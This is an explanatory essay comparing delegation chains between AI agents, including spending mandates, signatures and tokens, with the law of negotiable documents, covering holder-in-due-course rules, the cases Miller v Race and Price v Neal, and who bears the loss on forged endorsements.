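# Authority Passed Between AI Agents and the Law of Negotiable Documents

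## What one AI agent passes to another

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to act for a person or organisation, called its principal. It searches, fills in forms, places orders and pays. An agent that cannot do a whole job alone can hand part of it to another agent, often one run by a different company, and that agent can hand part of it on again. The grants of permission passed along with the work form a delegation chain. At the end of the chain, a relying party, such as a seller, bank or website, has to decide whether to act on a request from software it has never dealt with.

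Commercial law dealt with a similar situation long before computers. Merchants settled their debts with cheques, promissory notes (written promises to pay) and bills of lading, which a carrier issues for a cargo and which control who may collect it. These documents passed through many hands, and the last holder had often never met the first. Some were stolen or carried forged signatures, and judges and legislators had to decide which of several innocent people would bear the loss. The rules they made are the law of negotiable documents. Chains of AI agents raise the same question of who bears the loss, and so far it has few settled answers.

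For example, a company might let AI agent A, which does its buying, spend up to $10,000. A passes $4,000 of that authority to AI agent B, which another firm runs. B passes $1,500 of it to AI agent C, which orders goods from a seller that has never heard of the company or any of the three agents.

### Hand-offs between companies today

Parts of this example are already routine. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google launched in April 2025, lets AI agents find one another and hand over work. Each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents use the card to send that agent tasks. The Linux Foundation, which hosts A2A, counted more than 150 supporting organisations in *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) and reported live use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations. The count is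 the foundation's own and may include organisations that support the standard without running it.

Cases that name the companies involved are better evidence. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes how Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, hands long-running tasks to AI agents inside apps. It also describes how Tencent's WeChat is connecting to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers so that users can start a message or call through them. Schifter's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026) is an engineer's account from Eon, a cloud data company whose assistant sends questions to specialist AI agents. Customers can plug in an agent that Eon did not write and whose code Eon will never see. Schifter writes that one can call such an agent but cannot import it.

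In these cases, mostly work passes between companies, and the evidence that money does too is thinner. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), from the payments trade press, reports that AI agents already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, while companies are still working out how much authority to give them. Mastercard's *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?* (2026) promotes a product called Agent Pay for Machines. But at least one major payment standard does not yet cover the step from A to B, where one AI agent hands part of its spending limit to another. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification of a standard that Google began for purchases by AI agents, describes such a transfer as conceptually possible but outside its scope. The purchase through A, B and C therefore combines passing tasks between firms with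 giving AI agents a budget, two practices that mostly exist separately.

### The task, the authority and the duty to answer

When A turns to B, up to three things pass between them, and they need not pass together.

One thing an AI agent passes to another is the task, such as finding a supplier for certain goods and ordering them. Another is the authority to act, which may take the form of a password, a permission to use some system, or a spending limit. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, define authority as the scope of resources that someone may access and of effects they may produce. In their terms, a permission is a single allowed operation, and a grant hands over part of a user's authority on stated conditions. They also distinguish what an AI agent is able to do from what it is allowed to do. An agent that can reach a seller's order page may still not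 be allowed to place an order.

AI agents often pass on a task without the authority to carry it out. At Eon, Schifter explains, a specialist agent holds credentials for live systems that the general assistant should not have, so the assistant sends it the question without receiving the credentials. A2A separates tasks from authority in a similar way. An agent that lacks a permission can pause in the middle of a task and ask for it, and the request can pass up the chain until it reaches a person. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open-source project that began at Cisco, points out that the A2A specification leaves developers to decide what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how it can be cancelled. The specification does include a warning not to assume that an approval extends to later messages on the same task.

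The remaining thing is the obligation to answer for the result, which in practice means paying when it goes wrong. This obligation comes from contracts and general law, and no computer file creates it by itself. Because the law does not treat an AI agent as a person who can owe money, the obligation has to rest on a person or firm behind the agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, counts responsibility among the things that delegation assigns, and notes that in a chain from A to B to C, A has no direct contract with C. The company in the example is even further removed, since it may have no agreement with the firm that runs B and may not know that C exists.

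### Signatures, hashes and tokens

Authority passed between computers has to take the form of data, which is easy to invent, alter and copy. A few tools deal with parts of this problem.

A digital signature guards against invented or altered documents. The signer has two linked numbers, called keys, and keeps one secret while publishing the other. A program uses the secret key to compute a signature from a particular document. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the document. If somebody changes "$4,000" to "$40,000" after A has signed, the check fails. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this text, but not that the signer was the key's rightful owner or that the owner had any authority to give.

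A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a document of any length. The same document always produces the same hash, changing even one comma produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second document with the same hash. In AP2, the seller signs the contents of the finished order, and the buyer's signed permission includes the hash of that order, so the permission applies only to that order.

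AP2 calls such a permission a mandate, meaning a signed record of what a principal allows an AI agent to do and within what limits. Nishant Kaushik, technology chief of the FIDO Alliance (an industry body for sign-in standards), describes two stages of a mandate. An open mandate records the user's goals and constraints, such as a budget, before anything is in the basket. A closed mandate authorises a specific amount for a finished order. The company's $10,000 grant to A resembles an open mandate. If no human is there to approve the final order, the AI agent signs the closed mandate with its own key and presents it together with the open one. The seller's side then checks that the order keeps to the constraints.

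A token is a piece of data that a computer service accepts as proof of permission. A bearer token works for anyone who has a copy, while a key-bound token works only for a holder who can also prove possession of a particular secret key. An authorisation server issues tokens after checking who is asking and what the principal has allowed. A token typically states what the holder may do and until when. Other systems accept it because they trust the server that issued it. This is simple inside one company, but between companies somebody has to arrange the trust first. Under the usual method, as AGNTCY describes it, each AI agent must be registered in advance with each partner's authorisation server. The seller in the example has made no such arrangement with anyone in the chain.

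### Four ways the purchase can go wrong

Suppose B never gave C any authority. Whoever runs C made up the grant, or got hold of B's secret key and signed with it. The seller sees an apparently unbroken chain of grants from the company to C, but the grant from B to C is false.

In another case, every grant is real, but a thief copies C's token as it crosses the network and uses C's authority to order $1,500 of goods for delivery to another address.

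C might also exceed its limit, either with one order for $2,200 or with three $600 orders to different sellers who cannot see each other's orders. Limits are harder to enforce when several AI agents share them. If the $4,000 that A passes to B is deducted from A's own allowance, the company can never owe more than $10,000. If each figure limits only the agent that holds it, A can spend $10,000, B $4,000 and C $1,500, so the company can owe $15,500 even though every agent stayed within its limit. Preventing that requires a shared running total. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking authority, includes one. Before it issues a credential that works for a single purchase, it reserves the amount against both a limit per transaction and a limit on the total.

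In the last failure, the company wanted printer paper, and C orders $1,400 of paper in a size that fits none of the company's printers. The signatures are genuine, the token is with its rightful holder, and the sum is under the limit. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) makes this complaint about AP2, whose records can show what each participant saw in a disputed purchase but do not help a buyer whose AI agent bought something the buyer had not approved. Better checking could in principle stop the forged grant, the copied token and the order over the limit, but it cannot stop this order because nothing in the records is false.

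The line between an order over the limit and an unwanted one is not always clear. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) asks who is responsible when an AI agent books a trip over budget or buys something its user had told it not to buy. Whether a seller could have caught the forbidden purchase depends on where the user wrote the ban. Software can check a ban written in the mandate, but the seller can't see one that the user only typed into a chat window, so the purchase looks like any other valid order.

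### Why compare it with paper

For losses of this kind, the law usually starts from the maxim *nemo dat quod non habet*, "nobody can give what they do not have." A thief who sells a stolen bicycle to an honest buyer passes on no ownership, because the thief had none. The owner can reclaim the bicycle from that buyer or any later honest buyer, and each buyer who loses out has to pursue whoever sold it to them, so the rule protects owners and leaves buyers with the risk.

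The maxim concerns property, but it can also be applied to authority. If B may spend up to $4,000 of the company's money, it cannot authorize C to spend $5,000. Engineers build the same rule into delegation chains and call it attenuation. Each agent may pass on all or part of the authority it received, but no more. A forger has no authority to pass on, so by this logic a seller who shipped goods to C on a forged grant has no claim against the company.

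If *nemo dat* had no exceptions, everyone would have to investigate everyone earlier in the chain. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, defended an old rule that protected honest purchases in open markets, arguing that trade would soon stop if careful buyers could never be sure of keeping what they bought. Legislators have changed their minds about how far to protect honest buyers. Parliament abolished the open-market rule with effect from 1995, by which time it was helping people sell stolen goods.

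Negotiable documents are a long-standing exception to *nemo dat*, and the best known. Banknotes are the simplest example. In *Crawfurd v The Royal Bank*, a Scottish case of 1749, a Bank of Scotland note disappeared in the post and later reached the Royal Bank, which took it honestly. The man who had posted it could not get it back. A good-faith holder of a cheque, meaning someone who took it for value, honestly and without notice of any defect, can likewise have better rights than the person who passed it on.

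The seller in the example is in roughly the same position as someone who once took a cheque from a distant town. The claim has passed through several parties, and the seller can examine only the claim itself, because tracing three unknown parties would cost more than a $1,500 sale is worth. Even the name at the top of the chain may be missing. Schifter found that A2A has no set place to say who is asking, and Eon's workaround functions only because Eon controls both ends of the connection. The law of legal agents, people or firms who act for others with their consent, already makes some allowance for outsiders in this position. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says that third parties need not verify every claim of authority, provided the one making it appears to be acting for the principal in a reasonable way, and that this helps keep markets stable. Going from this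 principle to the law of cheques and bills of lading is an argument by analogy.

*Authenticated Delegation* instead favours making every grant verifiable, so that outsiders have less need to rely on appearances. This is the most serious challenge to the comparison. Merchants needed protection partly because they could not easily check a signature from another city, while a seller's computer can check a digital one in a fraction of a second. But AGNTCY concedes that verifying an AI agent's credential shows where the credential came from, and that whether to trust its issuer is a separate decision. Zhou and Zhang add that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next.

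Paper and tokens also differ in ways that checking cannot remove. Someone who endorses a cheque signs it over to the next holder and gives up the paper, but A keeps a copy of everything it sends to B and can still spend $6,000. A cheque is a claim to a fixed sum already stated on its face, while C's authority lets it create new debts for a company that has never heard of C.

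## How a negotiable document passes rights to a stranger

A cheque or promissory note starts as an ordinary contract, in which someone promises to pay money or orders a bank to pay it. Unenumerated's *from contracts to money* (2006), a blog essay on the history of banknotes, explains two ways it differs from other contracts. First, the right to payment merges into the paper, so whoever passes on the paper passes on the right, whereas holding a copy of an ordinary contract gives no rights under it. Second, a good-faith holder of the paper can be exempt from *nemo dat*, the rule that nobody can transfer a better right than they have.

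Suppose a bakery buys an oven and promises to pay the seller $10,000 in six months. The oven has a fault that costs $1,000 to repair, but the seller, who wants cash now, has already sold the debt to a finance company. If the promise was an ordinary contract, this sale is an assignment. The finance company gets only the rights the seller had, so the bakery can hold back $1,000. If the bakery signed a negotiable note instead, and the finance company bought it honestly and without notice of the fault, the bakery must pay the full $10,000 and then pursue the seller for the $1,000.

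The official comments to the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which the D.C. Council publishes with its statute, use the same figures. The UCC is a model law that US states have enacted, mostly with the same section numbers. Its Article 3 governs notes and cheques.

### The required form

The finance company gets this advantage only if the paper has the right form. Section 3-104, published in the district's code as the D.C. Council's *Negotiable instrument*, requires an unconditional promise or order to pay a fixed sum, with or without interest. The sum must be payable on demand or at a definite time. It must also be payable "to order", meaning to a named person or whomever that person directs, or "to bearer", meaning to whoever holds the paper. Apart from a few permitted terms, such as a clause about collateral, the paper may not require the signer to do anything except pay.

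These requirements let a stranger judge the document just by reading it. If the bakery promised to pay "provided the oven works", a buyer of the note would have to check whether the oven works. Whitman (2010), in *How Negotiability Has Fouled Up the Secondary Mortgage Market*, quotes a Pennsylvania court that in 1846 called a negotiable note "a courier without luggage".

Courts apply the test strictly. The Nebraska Legislature's *Negotiable instrument* summarises a 2012 case in which the state's supreme court allowed a note's interest rate to vary but required a fixed principal. A promise to pay up to some limit would therefore fail the test, and an AI agent's mandate usually contains such a limit.

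The word "order" or "bearer" also shows that the signer has used a negotiable form. Someone who wants to sign an ordinary promise can leave out both words, or stamp the note "not negotiable". Neither step works for a cheque, because people accept cheques without studying the wording. If a document falls outside Article 3, the original parties can still agree that a later buyer will have a good-faith holder's rights. Under the D.C. Council's comments, courts may also apply the article's rules by analogy where the facts justify it.

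### Delivery and endorsement

To pass on a bearer note, the holder only has to hand it over. The handover need not be voluntary, so a thief who takes a bearer note becomes its holder, according to the drafters' comments, which the D.C. Council reprints. As holder, the thief can demand payment and pass the note on, but does not become its owner, and the owner can sue to get it back.

A note payable to the order of a named person also needs that person's endorsement. The Arizona Legislature's *Special indorsement; blank indorsement; anomalous indorsement* distinguishes two main ways to sign. If the oven seller writes "pay Acme Finance" and signs, only Acme can pass the note on, by signing it too. If the seller only signs, this endorsement in blank turns the note into a bearer note, which anyone can pass on by hand, including a thief. Acme can remove that risk by writing its own name above the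 seller's signature.

An endorser has little power to limit how a note or cheque is later transferred or paid. Under the Maine Legislature's *Restrictive indorsement*, the words "pay Acme only" do not stop Acme from transferring the note, and anyone who later pays or buys it may ignore a condition that an endorser has added. The words "for deposit" have more effect. A bank that takes the cheque for deposit is liable unless the money reaches the endorser or goes where the endorsement directs. Later banks can generally disregard the instruction.

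An endorser also cannot negotiate only part of an instrument. According to the comments in the D.C. Council's edition, an endorsement that reads "Pay A one-half" makes nobody a holder and works at most as a partial assignment. Delegation chains depend on both partial transfers and conditions, which this law restricts. Agent A hands agent B only $4,000 of its $10,000 and may attach conditions that B must pass on to agent C.

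Core2Learn's textbook chapter *Indorsements* explains that a transfer without the required endorsement is only an assignment. The buyer can still enforce the note with whatever rights the seller had, but must prove how it acquired them. A buyer who paid for the note can insist that the seller sign it. But if the buyer learns of a fraud before the seller signs, the buyer can no longer become a good-faith holder in its own right. A forged endorsement generally doesn't make anyone a holder, and separate rules determine who bears the loss.

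### Who counts as a good-faith holder

US law calls the good-faith holder a "holder in due course". Section 3-302, which the West Virginia Legislature publishes as *Holder in due course*, sets several conditions besides possession of a properly endorsed document.

The paper must look genuine when the buyer takes it. If it has visible signs of forgery or alteration, or gaps that cast doubt on its authenticity, the buyer is not protected, even if they suspected nothing.

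The buyer must also give value. Someone who received the note as a gift does not qualify, and a buyer who has paid only part of the price gets only part of the protection. In an example from the comments that the D.C. Council publishes, a buyer agrees to pay $900 for a $1,000 note, pays $500, and then discovers that the seller obtained the note by fraud. The buyer has paid five-ninths of the price, so it is protected for five-ninths of the note, or $555.55. This gives the buyer a share of the profit it bargained for. A lender who takes a $1,000 note as security for a $600 debt is protected only up to $600.

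Good faith means honesty together with reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing, so an honest buyer who ignores those standards can fail the test.

The last condition is that the buyer had no notice of certain problems. These are:

- that the note is overdue, that someone has already refused to pay it, or that another note in the same series is in default;
- that it carries an unauthorised signature or an alteration;
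- that someone else claims to own it;
- that someone liable on it has a reason not to pay, or a claim that would reduce the amount.

A buyer has notice of a problem if they actually know of it or if the facts would give them reason to know of it. Notice counts only if it arrives in time for the buyer to act on it. A public filing is not notice by itself, so a buyer of notes has no general duty to search registers before each purchase.

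A person who inherits a note, buys it at a court-ordered sale or takes it in a bulk purchase outside the seller's ordinary business does not get this protection and has only the previous holder's rights. The drafters' example of a bulk purchase is a bank buying much of the paper held by another bank that is close to insolvency.

### *Miller v Race*

The leading English case on stolen banknotes is much older than these statutes. Unenumerated reprints part of the judgment. On 11 December 1756 William Finney posted a Bank of England note for £21 10s, payable to himself or bearer, to a man in Chipping Norton. A robber took it from the mail that night. The next day an innkeeper named Miller accepted it at full value in the course of business. On 13 December Finney asked the Bank to stop payment, and the Bank agreed after he gave security against any loss it might suffer. When Miller presented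 the note, a clerk named Race refused to pay it or give it back, and Miller sued him.

Race's lawyer, Sir Richard Lloyd, argued that the note was property, or evidence of a debt, and that Miller could get no right to it from a robber. This was in substance a *nemo dat* argument. Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, answered in 1758 that Lloyd was wrong to compare banknotes with such things, because people paid and received them as cash. He said trade would suffer if everyone who accepted a banknote risked losing it to an earlier owner.

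Miller won. Mansfield said in *Miller v Race* that the owner of stolen money can sue for it until someone has paid it away honestly, so Finney could have recovered the note from the robber. Once someone had paid the note away honestly, the loss was likely to fall on Finney, who had given the Bank security.

Mansfield protected only some holders of stolen notes. Miller had taken a fairly small one, in the ordinary course of business, from someone who looked like a gentleman. Mansfield said that a note for £1,000 might have been suspicious, and that any collusion with the robber would have changed the case. Finney's request to stop payment would not defeat Miller under the modern conditions either, because Miller had taken the note the day before Finney made it.

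### What the signer can still argue

Finney claimed to own the note. Section 3-306, the D.C. Council's *Claims to an instrument*, lets owners bring such claims against ordinary takers but not against a good-faith holder. The bakery, by contrast, signed the note and now has a reason not to pay it in full. Section 3-305, the West Virginia Legislature's *Defenses and claims in recoupment*, determines which reasons it can use against a good-faith holder.

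Most everyday complaints don't excuse the bakery from paying a good-faith holder. It must pay even if the oven never arrived, the seller lied about it, or the bakery signed because of a mistake, and it cannot deduct the $1,000 repair. It could raise all of these points against a taker who is not a good-faith holder, but it could use the repair claim only to reduce what it still owed, not to recover any excess repair cost from that taker.

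A few defences survive even against a good-faith holder. The comments in the D.C. Council's edition explain where the lines fall:

- **Age.** A minor can refuse to pay to the extent that state law would let them escape an ordinary contract. The drafters accept that an innocent buyer will sometimes lose as a result.
- **Duress, incapacity and illegality.** These count only if state law makes the obligation entirely void. A note signed at gunpoint is void. One signed under a threat to prosecute the signer's son for theft may be merely voidable, meaning that the signer could cancel it, and a good-faith holder can then enforce it.
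- **Fraud about the document itself.** This protects someone whom a trickster persuades to sign a note in the belief that it is a receipt. The signer must have had no reasonable opportunity to learn the truth, and courts consider education, business experience and ability to read English.
- **Bankruptcy.** If insolvency proceedings have discharged the signer's debt, the discharge is good against everyone.

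A person whose signature someone else forged is generally in a stronger position still, having made no promise on the note at all.

Most of these cases concern whether the signer made a binding promise. A bakery that knowingly signed a note has put a promise into circulation, even if the oven seller lied to get it. The law makes the bakery, rather than an honest stranger, bear the risk of having trusted the seller. But the law does not protect a holder from claims about its own conduct. If the finance company had sold the faulty oven itself, the bakery could still raise the $1,000 claim against it.

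### The shelter rule

A good-faith holder's protection would be worth less if it ended when the holder sold the note. Suppose the finance company buys the note honestly, and the local newspaper then reports that the oven seller is a fraud. If every later buyer who had read the report took the note subject to the bakery's defences, the company might not be able to sell it.

The shelter rule prevents this by passing a good-faith holder's rights to the next person along with the note. In one example the D.C. Council reprints, X buys a note as a good-faith holder. After the note is overdue, X passes it to Y, who knows about the fraud behind it. Y could not qualify as a good-faith holder independently, but takes X's rights and can make the signer pay. The drafters justify this result by saying that X should have a free market in which to sell the note.

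The rule has one exception. A person who obtained a note by fraud cannot gain better rights to it by selling it to a good-faith buyer and then buying it back.

### What each endorser promises

The D.C. Council's *Obligation of issuer of note or cashier’s check* places the primary duty to pay the note on the bakery, as its issuer. Under section 3-415, the West Virginia Legislature's *Obligation of indorser*, anyone who endorses the note must also pay it if it is dishonoured, meaning that the person who should have paid it does not.

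Suppose the oven seller endorses the note to Acme Finance, Acme endorses it to a bank, and the bakery fails to pay. The bank can demand the money from Acme or from the seller. If Acme pays, it can recover from the seller, who endorsed before it. The loss can pass back along the chain until it reaches an endorser who cannot recover from anyone earlier. English law is much the same. The European Association of Private International Law's *Section 72 of the Bills of Exchange Act 1882* (2025) describes endorsers as guaranteeing an obligation that is mainly someone else's.

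The promise has limits. Where the Code requires notice of dishonour, an endorser who does not receive it is no longer liable. The endorser of a cheque is also released if nobody presents it for payment or deposits it within 30 days of the endorsement. An endorser can avoid making the promise by adding "without recourse". The buyer can then see that this signature transfers the note without guaranteeing it, and can offer less. Someone who passes on a bearer note without signing makes no such promise either, though Core2Learn notes that the immediate buyer still gets certain warranties.

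Because of this promise, each signature on a note may add another person who will pay, which can make the note safer. In a chain of AI agents, however, B's digital signature on its grant to C does not by itself oblige the firm behind B to pay the seller if the company at the top refuses.

### Bills of lading

A bill of lading does for goods much of what a note does for money. The carrier promises to deliver the cargo to the order of, say, a cotton merchant. The merchant can sell the cotton while it is still at sea by endorsing the bill and handing it over. An honest buyer can take the cotton free of some earlier claims, even if the person who passed on the bill had no right to do so. Electronic bills work similarly, but the holder has exclusive control of a record instead of possession of the paper.

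Article 7 of the UCC, which covers these documents, requires the buyer to take the bill in the regular course of business or financing, a condition that does not apply to notes. The drafters, in comments that the D.C. Council publishes, ask whether a merchant would reasonably deal with the person passing on the bill. Their examples of people who would not qualify are a tramp and a professor with a bill for somebody else's hides or cotton. A buyer who gets the goods at a price suspiciously below the market also gets no protection.

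Endorsers of these bills promise less, and under a section of the D.C. Code they are not liable if the carrier fails to deliver. A bill also does not cure every defect in title that arose before the carrier issued it. If a thief steals cotton from a warehouse and ships it, an honest buyer of the bill generally still loses to the cotton's owner, because the owner never entrusted the cotton to the thief.

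### Does anyone still need it?

These rules suited merchants who passed paper from hand to hand, and critics doubt that they suit much else. Albert Rosenthal asked in the title of a 1971 article who needed negotiability. Whitman reports that Ronald Mann concluded in 1997 that negotiability was largely irrelevant in consumer and commercial payment systems. Rogers (2012) challenged the basic assumptions of the law of cheques and notes in *The end of negotiable instruments* and proposed changes to suit newer payment technology. He had earlier been the principal drafter of the UCC's rules for electronic holdings of shares and bonds.

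Whitman's evidence comes from the American mortgage market. In 2010 the standard note for a home loan was 1,455 words long. Sensible investors decided whether to buy one based on what the house was worth, who owned it and how much the borrower earned, not on the note's wording. Investors buying hundreds of loans at once could not check each one, so they published standards and made the lender warrant that every loan met them.

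Whitman argues that negotiability created problems for this system. Courts struggled to decide whether such long notes qualified as negotiable. Each sale required the seller to deliver the original paper, which many firms neglected to do. And investors who could collect despite a borrower's defences had less reason to avoid dishonest lenders.

Dolan (2013), by contrast, argues in *What Ever Happened to the Poor Old Doctrine of Negotiability?* that history and current commercial practice both show the doctrine's value. The economists Kahn and Roberds (2002) credit it with making trade much more efficient as it developed, because people who accept transferable debts need to know who will bear the loss if someone defaults. Legislators still use the doctrine, and according to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), reforms in Peru and Colombia have made electronic invoices negotiable so that businesses can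 sell their unpaid invoices to financiers.

The two sides may be describing different markets. An unpaid invoice can be short and simple enough that its buyer needs to ask few questions, while a mortgage depends on facts that no note can contain. An AI agent's authority to buy goods seems more like the mortgage, since a seller may need to know about the principal, the limits on the agent's authority and what the agent has already spent. If so, the investors' solution of published standards backed by warranties may be a better model than negotiability.

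### Why consumers got their defences back

The strongest complaint against negotiability concerned people who never meant to use it. Eggert (2002) argues in *Held Up in Due Course* that the doctrine worked fairly well while signers of negotiable paper understood what it did. Later statutes made negotiability depend on the document's form, whether or not the signer understood the consequences.

In the twentieth century this hurt many Americans who bought household goods or home improvements on credit. The customer signed a note, and the seller quickly sold it to a finance company. If the new roof leaked or the goods never came, the customer still had to pay the finance company and could complain only to the seller, who might have disappeared.

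The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, responded with its Holder Rule, which took effect in 1976. Sellers who extend credit to consumers must include a notice in the contract that makes any later holder subject to the customer's claims and defences against the seller. The rule also covers many loans from lenders to whom the seller refers customers. A customer with a leaking roof can therefore refuse to pay the finance company and can sometimes recover money already paid. Under the notice, the customer cannot recover more from the holder than they have paid.

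The FTC reasoned that finance companies were better able than customers to deal with bad sellers. A customer usually deals with a roofer once, but a company that buys hundreds of the roofer's contracts can notice a pattern of complaints, stop buying, or make the roofer repay it.

The UCC is subject to rules of this kind. A note that carries the notice cannot have a holder in due course, even if its buyer is honest. A dishonest seller might leave the notice out, so a 2002 revision of Article 3, adopted by only some states, treats the note as though it included the notice.

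The Holder Rule applies to purchases of goods and services, so it doesn't cover an ordinary loan to buy a house. Whitman points out that a borrower whom the original lender deceived on such a loan may be unable to raise the fraud as a defense against an investor who bought the note. To fix this, Whitman proposes changing Article 3 so that mortgage notes are no longer negotiable.

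## Who bears the loss when an endorsement is forged

A thief who steals a document payable to a named person needs that person's endorsement to pass it on, so the thief must forge it. Legal systems disagree about who should bear the loss when no one detects the forgery. In a chain of AI agents, the nearest equivalent is a forged grant of authority from agent B to agent C.

### Why a forged name breaks the chain

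Suppose a thief steals a cheque payable to a carpenter and writes the carpenter's name on the back. Under section 24 of Britain's *Bills of Exchange Act 1882*, a forged signature is "wholly inoperative", so nobody can acquire through it a right to keep the cheque or enforce it. The cheque is legally still unendorsed and payable to the carpenter. A shopkeeper who buys it from the thief is therefore not its holder, and neither is any later buyer, however many genuine endorsements follow. Their honesty makes no difference, because only a holder can benefit from good faith. The result is the same under US law.

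If the cheque is payable to bearer, or the carpenter has already endorsed it in blank, an honest buyer gets good title even from a thief, as Miller did with Finney's banknote. A forged endorsement on such a cheque usually doesn't affect the buyer's title, because the cheque could be transferred without it. If the carpenter endorses the cheque in blank and gives it to a plumber, and a thief steals it and forges the plumber's name, an honest buyer can still rely on the carpenter's genuine signature.

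Owners can protect themselves by leaving the back of a cheque unsigned until they reach the bank. English law offers other precautions. Two parallel lines across the face of a cheque make it a crossed cheque, which the paying bank should pay only to another bank. If the words "not negotiable" are added, the cheque can still be transferred, but whoever takes it gets no better title than the person they took it from. Since 1992, the words "account payee" on a crossed cheque have prevented any transfer, so even a genuine endorsement would give the shopkeeper nothing.

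### Following the loss on a $10,000 cheque

A hotel owes a carpenter $10,000 and pays with a cheque to the carpenter's order. A thief takes the cheque from the carpenter's van, forges the carpenter's endorsement and sells the cheque to a shopkeeper for $10,000 in cash and goods. The shopkeeper endorses and deposits it. The shopkeeper's bank collects $10,000 from the hotel's bank, which deducts the sum from the hotel's account.

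At this point the hotel has lost $10,000 and the carpenter has received nothing. The shopkeeper and the two banks are no worse off than before. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the claims then run back towards the thief:

1. The hotel claims from its own bank. As the court in *Insurance Co. of North America v. Purdue National Bank* explained, a bank may pay money from a customer's account only as the customer ordered. The hotel ordered payment to the carpenter, so the bank must restore the $10,000, and the hotel can use it to pay the carpenter.
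2. The hotel's bank claims from the shopkeeper's bank. Under section 3-417, which PocketLaw's *Presentment warranties* reprints with the drafters' comments, whoever obtains payment of a cheque warrants to the paying bank that they were entitled to enforce it. The drafters explain that this is in effect a promise that no endorsement is missing or unauthorised. The promise was false, so the shopkeeper's bank owes $10,000 plus expenses and lost interest.
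3. The shopkeeper's bank claims from the shopkeeper. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 3-416*, anyone who transfers a cheque for consideration warrants that all the signatures on it are authentic and authorised. The shopkeeper has to repay the $10,000.
4. The shopkeeper has the same claim against the thief, who also transferred the cheque for consideration. If the thief has disappeared or spent the money, the shopkeeper bears the loss.

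The loss falls on the solvent party closest to the thief. If the shopkeeper is bankrupt, the third claim is worth little and the shopkeeper's bank bears most or all of the loss. If the shopkeeper had sold the cheque to a second shop, there would be one more claim, but the last would still be against the shopkeeper.

The hotel's bank can claim directly from the shopkeeper, without going through the shopkeeper's bank, because the presentment warranty in section 3-417 also binds earlier transferors. The hotel, which wrote the cheque, cannot use the warranty this way. According to the comments that PocketLaw reprints, the drafters rejected a 1978 California decision that had let the writer of a cheque rely on it.

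The words "without recourse" remove an endorser's promise to pay, but nobody can disclaim these warranties on a cheque. The drafters reasoned that banks normally pay cheques by machine and rely on the warranties, so no one at the paying bank would read a disclaimer.

The warranties are also strict, so the shopkeeper is liable despite honestly believing the endorsement was genuine, and the hotel's bank can recover even if it was careless in paying. The main exceptions apply when the hotel's own conduct helped the forger. A claimant must give notice within 30 days of having reason to know of the breach and who is liable for it. If the shopkeeper loses a chance to recover $4,000 from the thief because the notice was late, the shopkeeper's liability falls by that amount.

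BankersOnline illustrates the procedure with a $400 cheque that a supermarket cashed on a forged endorsement and then deposited. An officer at the paying bank sent the cheque and a sworn statement of the forgery to the supermarket's bank and asked for the $400. The notes to the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *Presentment warranties* include a real case, *King v. White* (1998), in which an attorney forged a client's endorsement. The insurers that paid were entitled to recover from the bank that took the deposit, and that bank was entitled to recover from the attorney.

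### England's shorter route

In England the shopkeeper is also likely to end up with the loss, but the hotel's bank does not bear it even at first. Section 60 of the *Bills of Exchange Act 1882* protects a bank that pays a cheque in good faith and in the ordinary course of business, even if an endorsement is forged. The law treats the bank as having paid properly, so the bank does not have to refund the hotel.

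Section 80 can protect the hotel too if the cheque was crossed, it had already reached the carpenter, and the hotel's bank paid another bank in good faith and without negligence. The law then treats the hotel as having paid the carpenter, who cannot ask it for a second payment. The carpenter's claim is against people who dealt with the cheque without a right to it, starting with the shopkeeper.

English law thus protects the payer, but not the buyer, from a forged endorsement. Whether to protect the payer and whether to protect the buyer are separate questions, and the answers are different under the Geneva rule and the 1988 UN convention.

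### *Price v Neal*

Now suppose the thief instead steals a blank cheque from the hotel's office. He makes it out to himself for $10,000, forges the hotel's signature, endorses the cheque in his own name and sells it to the shopkeeper. This time the endorsement is genuine, but the signature of the drawer, the person whose account the money is to come from, is forged.

The hotel gets its money back from its bank as before, because it never ordered a payment. The bank cannot pass the loss on, so it bears the $10,000. Under the presentment warranty, the shopkeeper and the shopkeeper's bank promise only that they do not know the drawer's signature to be unauthorised, and that was true. The shopkeeper also promised, under section 3-416, that every signature was authentic, but that promise is for people who buy a cheque. The Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes notes in its comment that the payer,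 here the hotel's bank, cannot rely on it.

The result depends on whether the bank has paid. If it spots the forgery and refuses the cheque, the shopkeeper's bank can claim against the shopkeeper under the broader warranty, and the shopkeeper loses the $10,000.

The rule comes from *Price v Neal* (1762), another decision of Lord Mansfield. Price had paid Neal £40 on each of two forged bills of exchange, which Neal had bought honestly. A bill of exchange is a written order from one person, the drawer, telling another to pay. A cheque is a bill drawn on a bank and payable on demand. Price sued to get the £80 back and lost. Mansfield held that Price had to satisfy himself that the signature was the drawer's before accepting or paying the bills.

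Judge Chasanow (1994), in *Bank of Glen Burnie v. Loyola Federal Savings Bank*, gives two justifications for the rule. Traditionally, courts expected a paying bank to know its customer's signature and so to be better at detecting a forgery. The modern justification is finality, because it is better for a transaction to end with payment than for a later discovery to upset a whole series of dealings.

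The facts of that case somewhat weaken the first justification. In May 1991 Nina Tinkler stole blank cheques from her parents' home, signed her mother's name on the front and back of ten of them, and cashed them for $5,725 with seven tellers at three branches of the Bank of Glen Burnie. The bank's policy was to check a driver's licence, but nothing on the cheques indicated that any teller had done so. Loyola, where the parents had their account, paid all ten.

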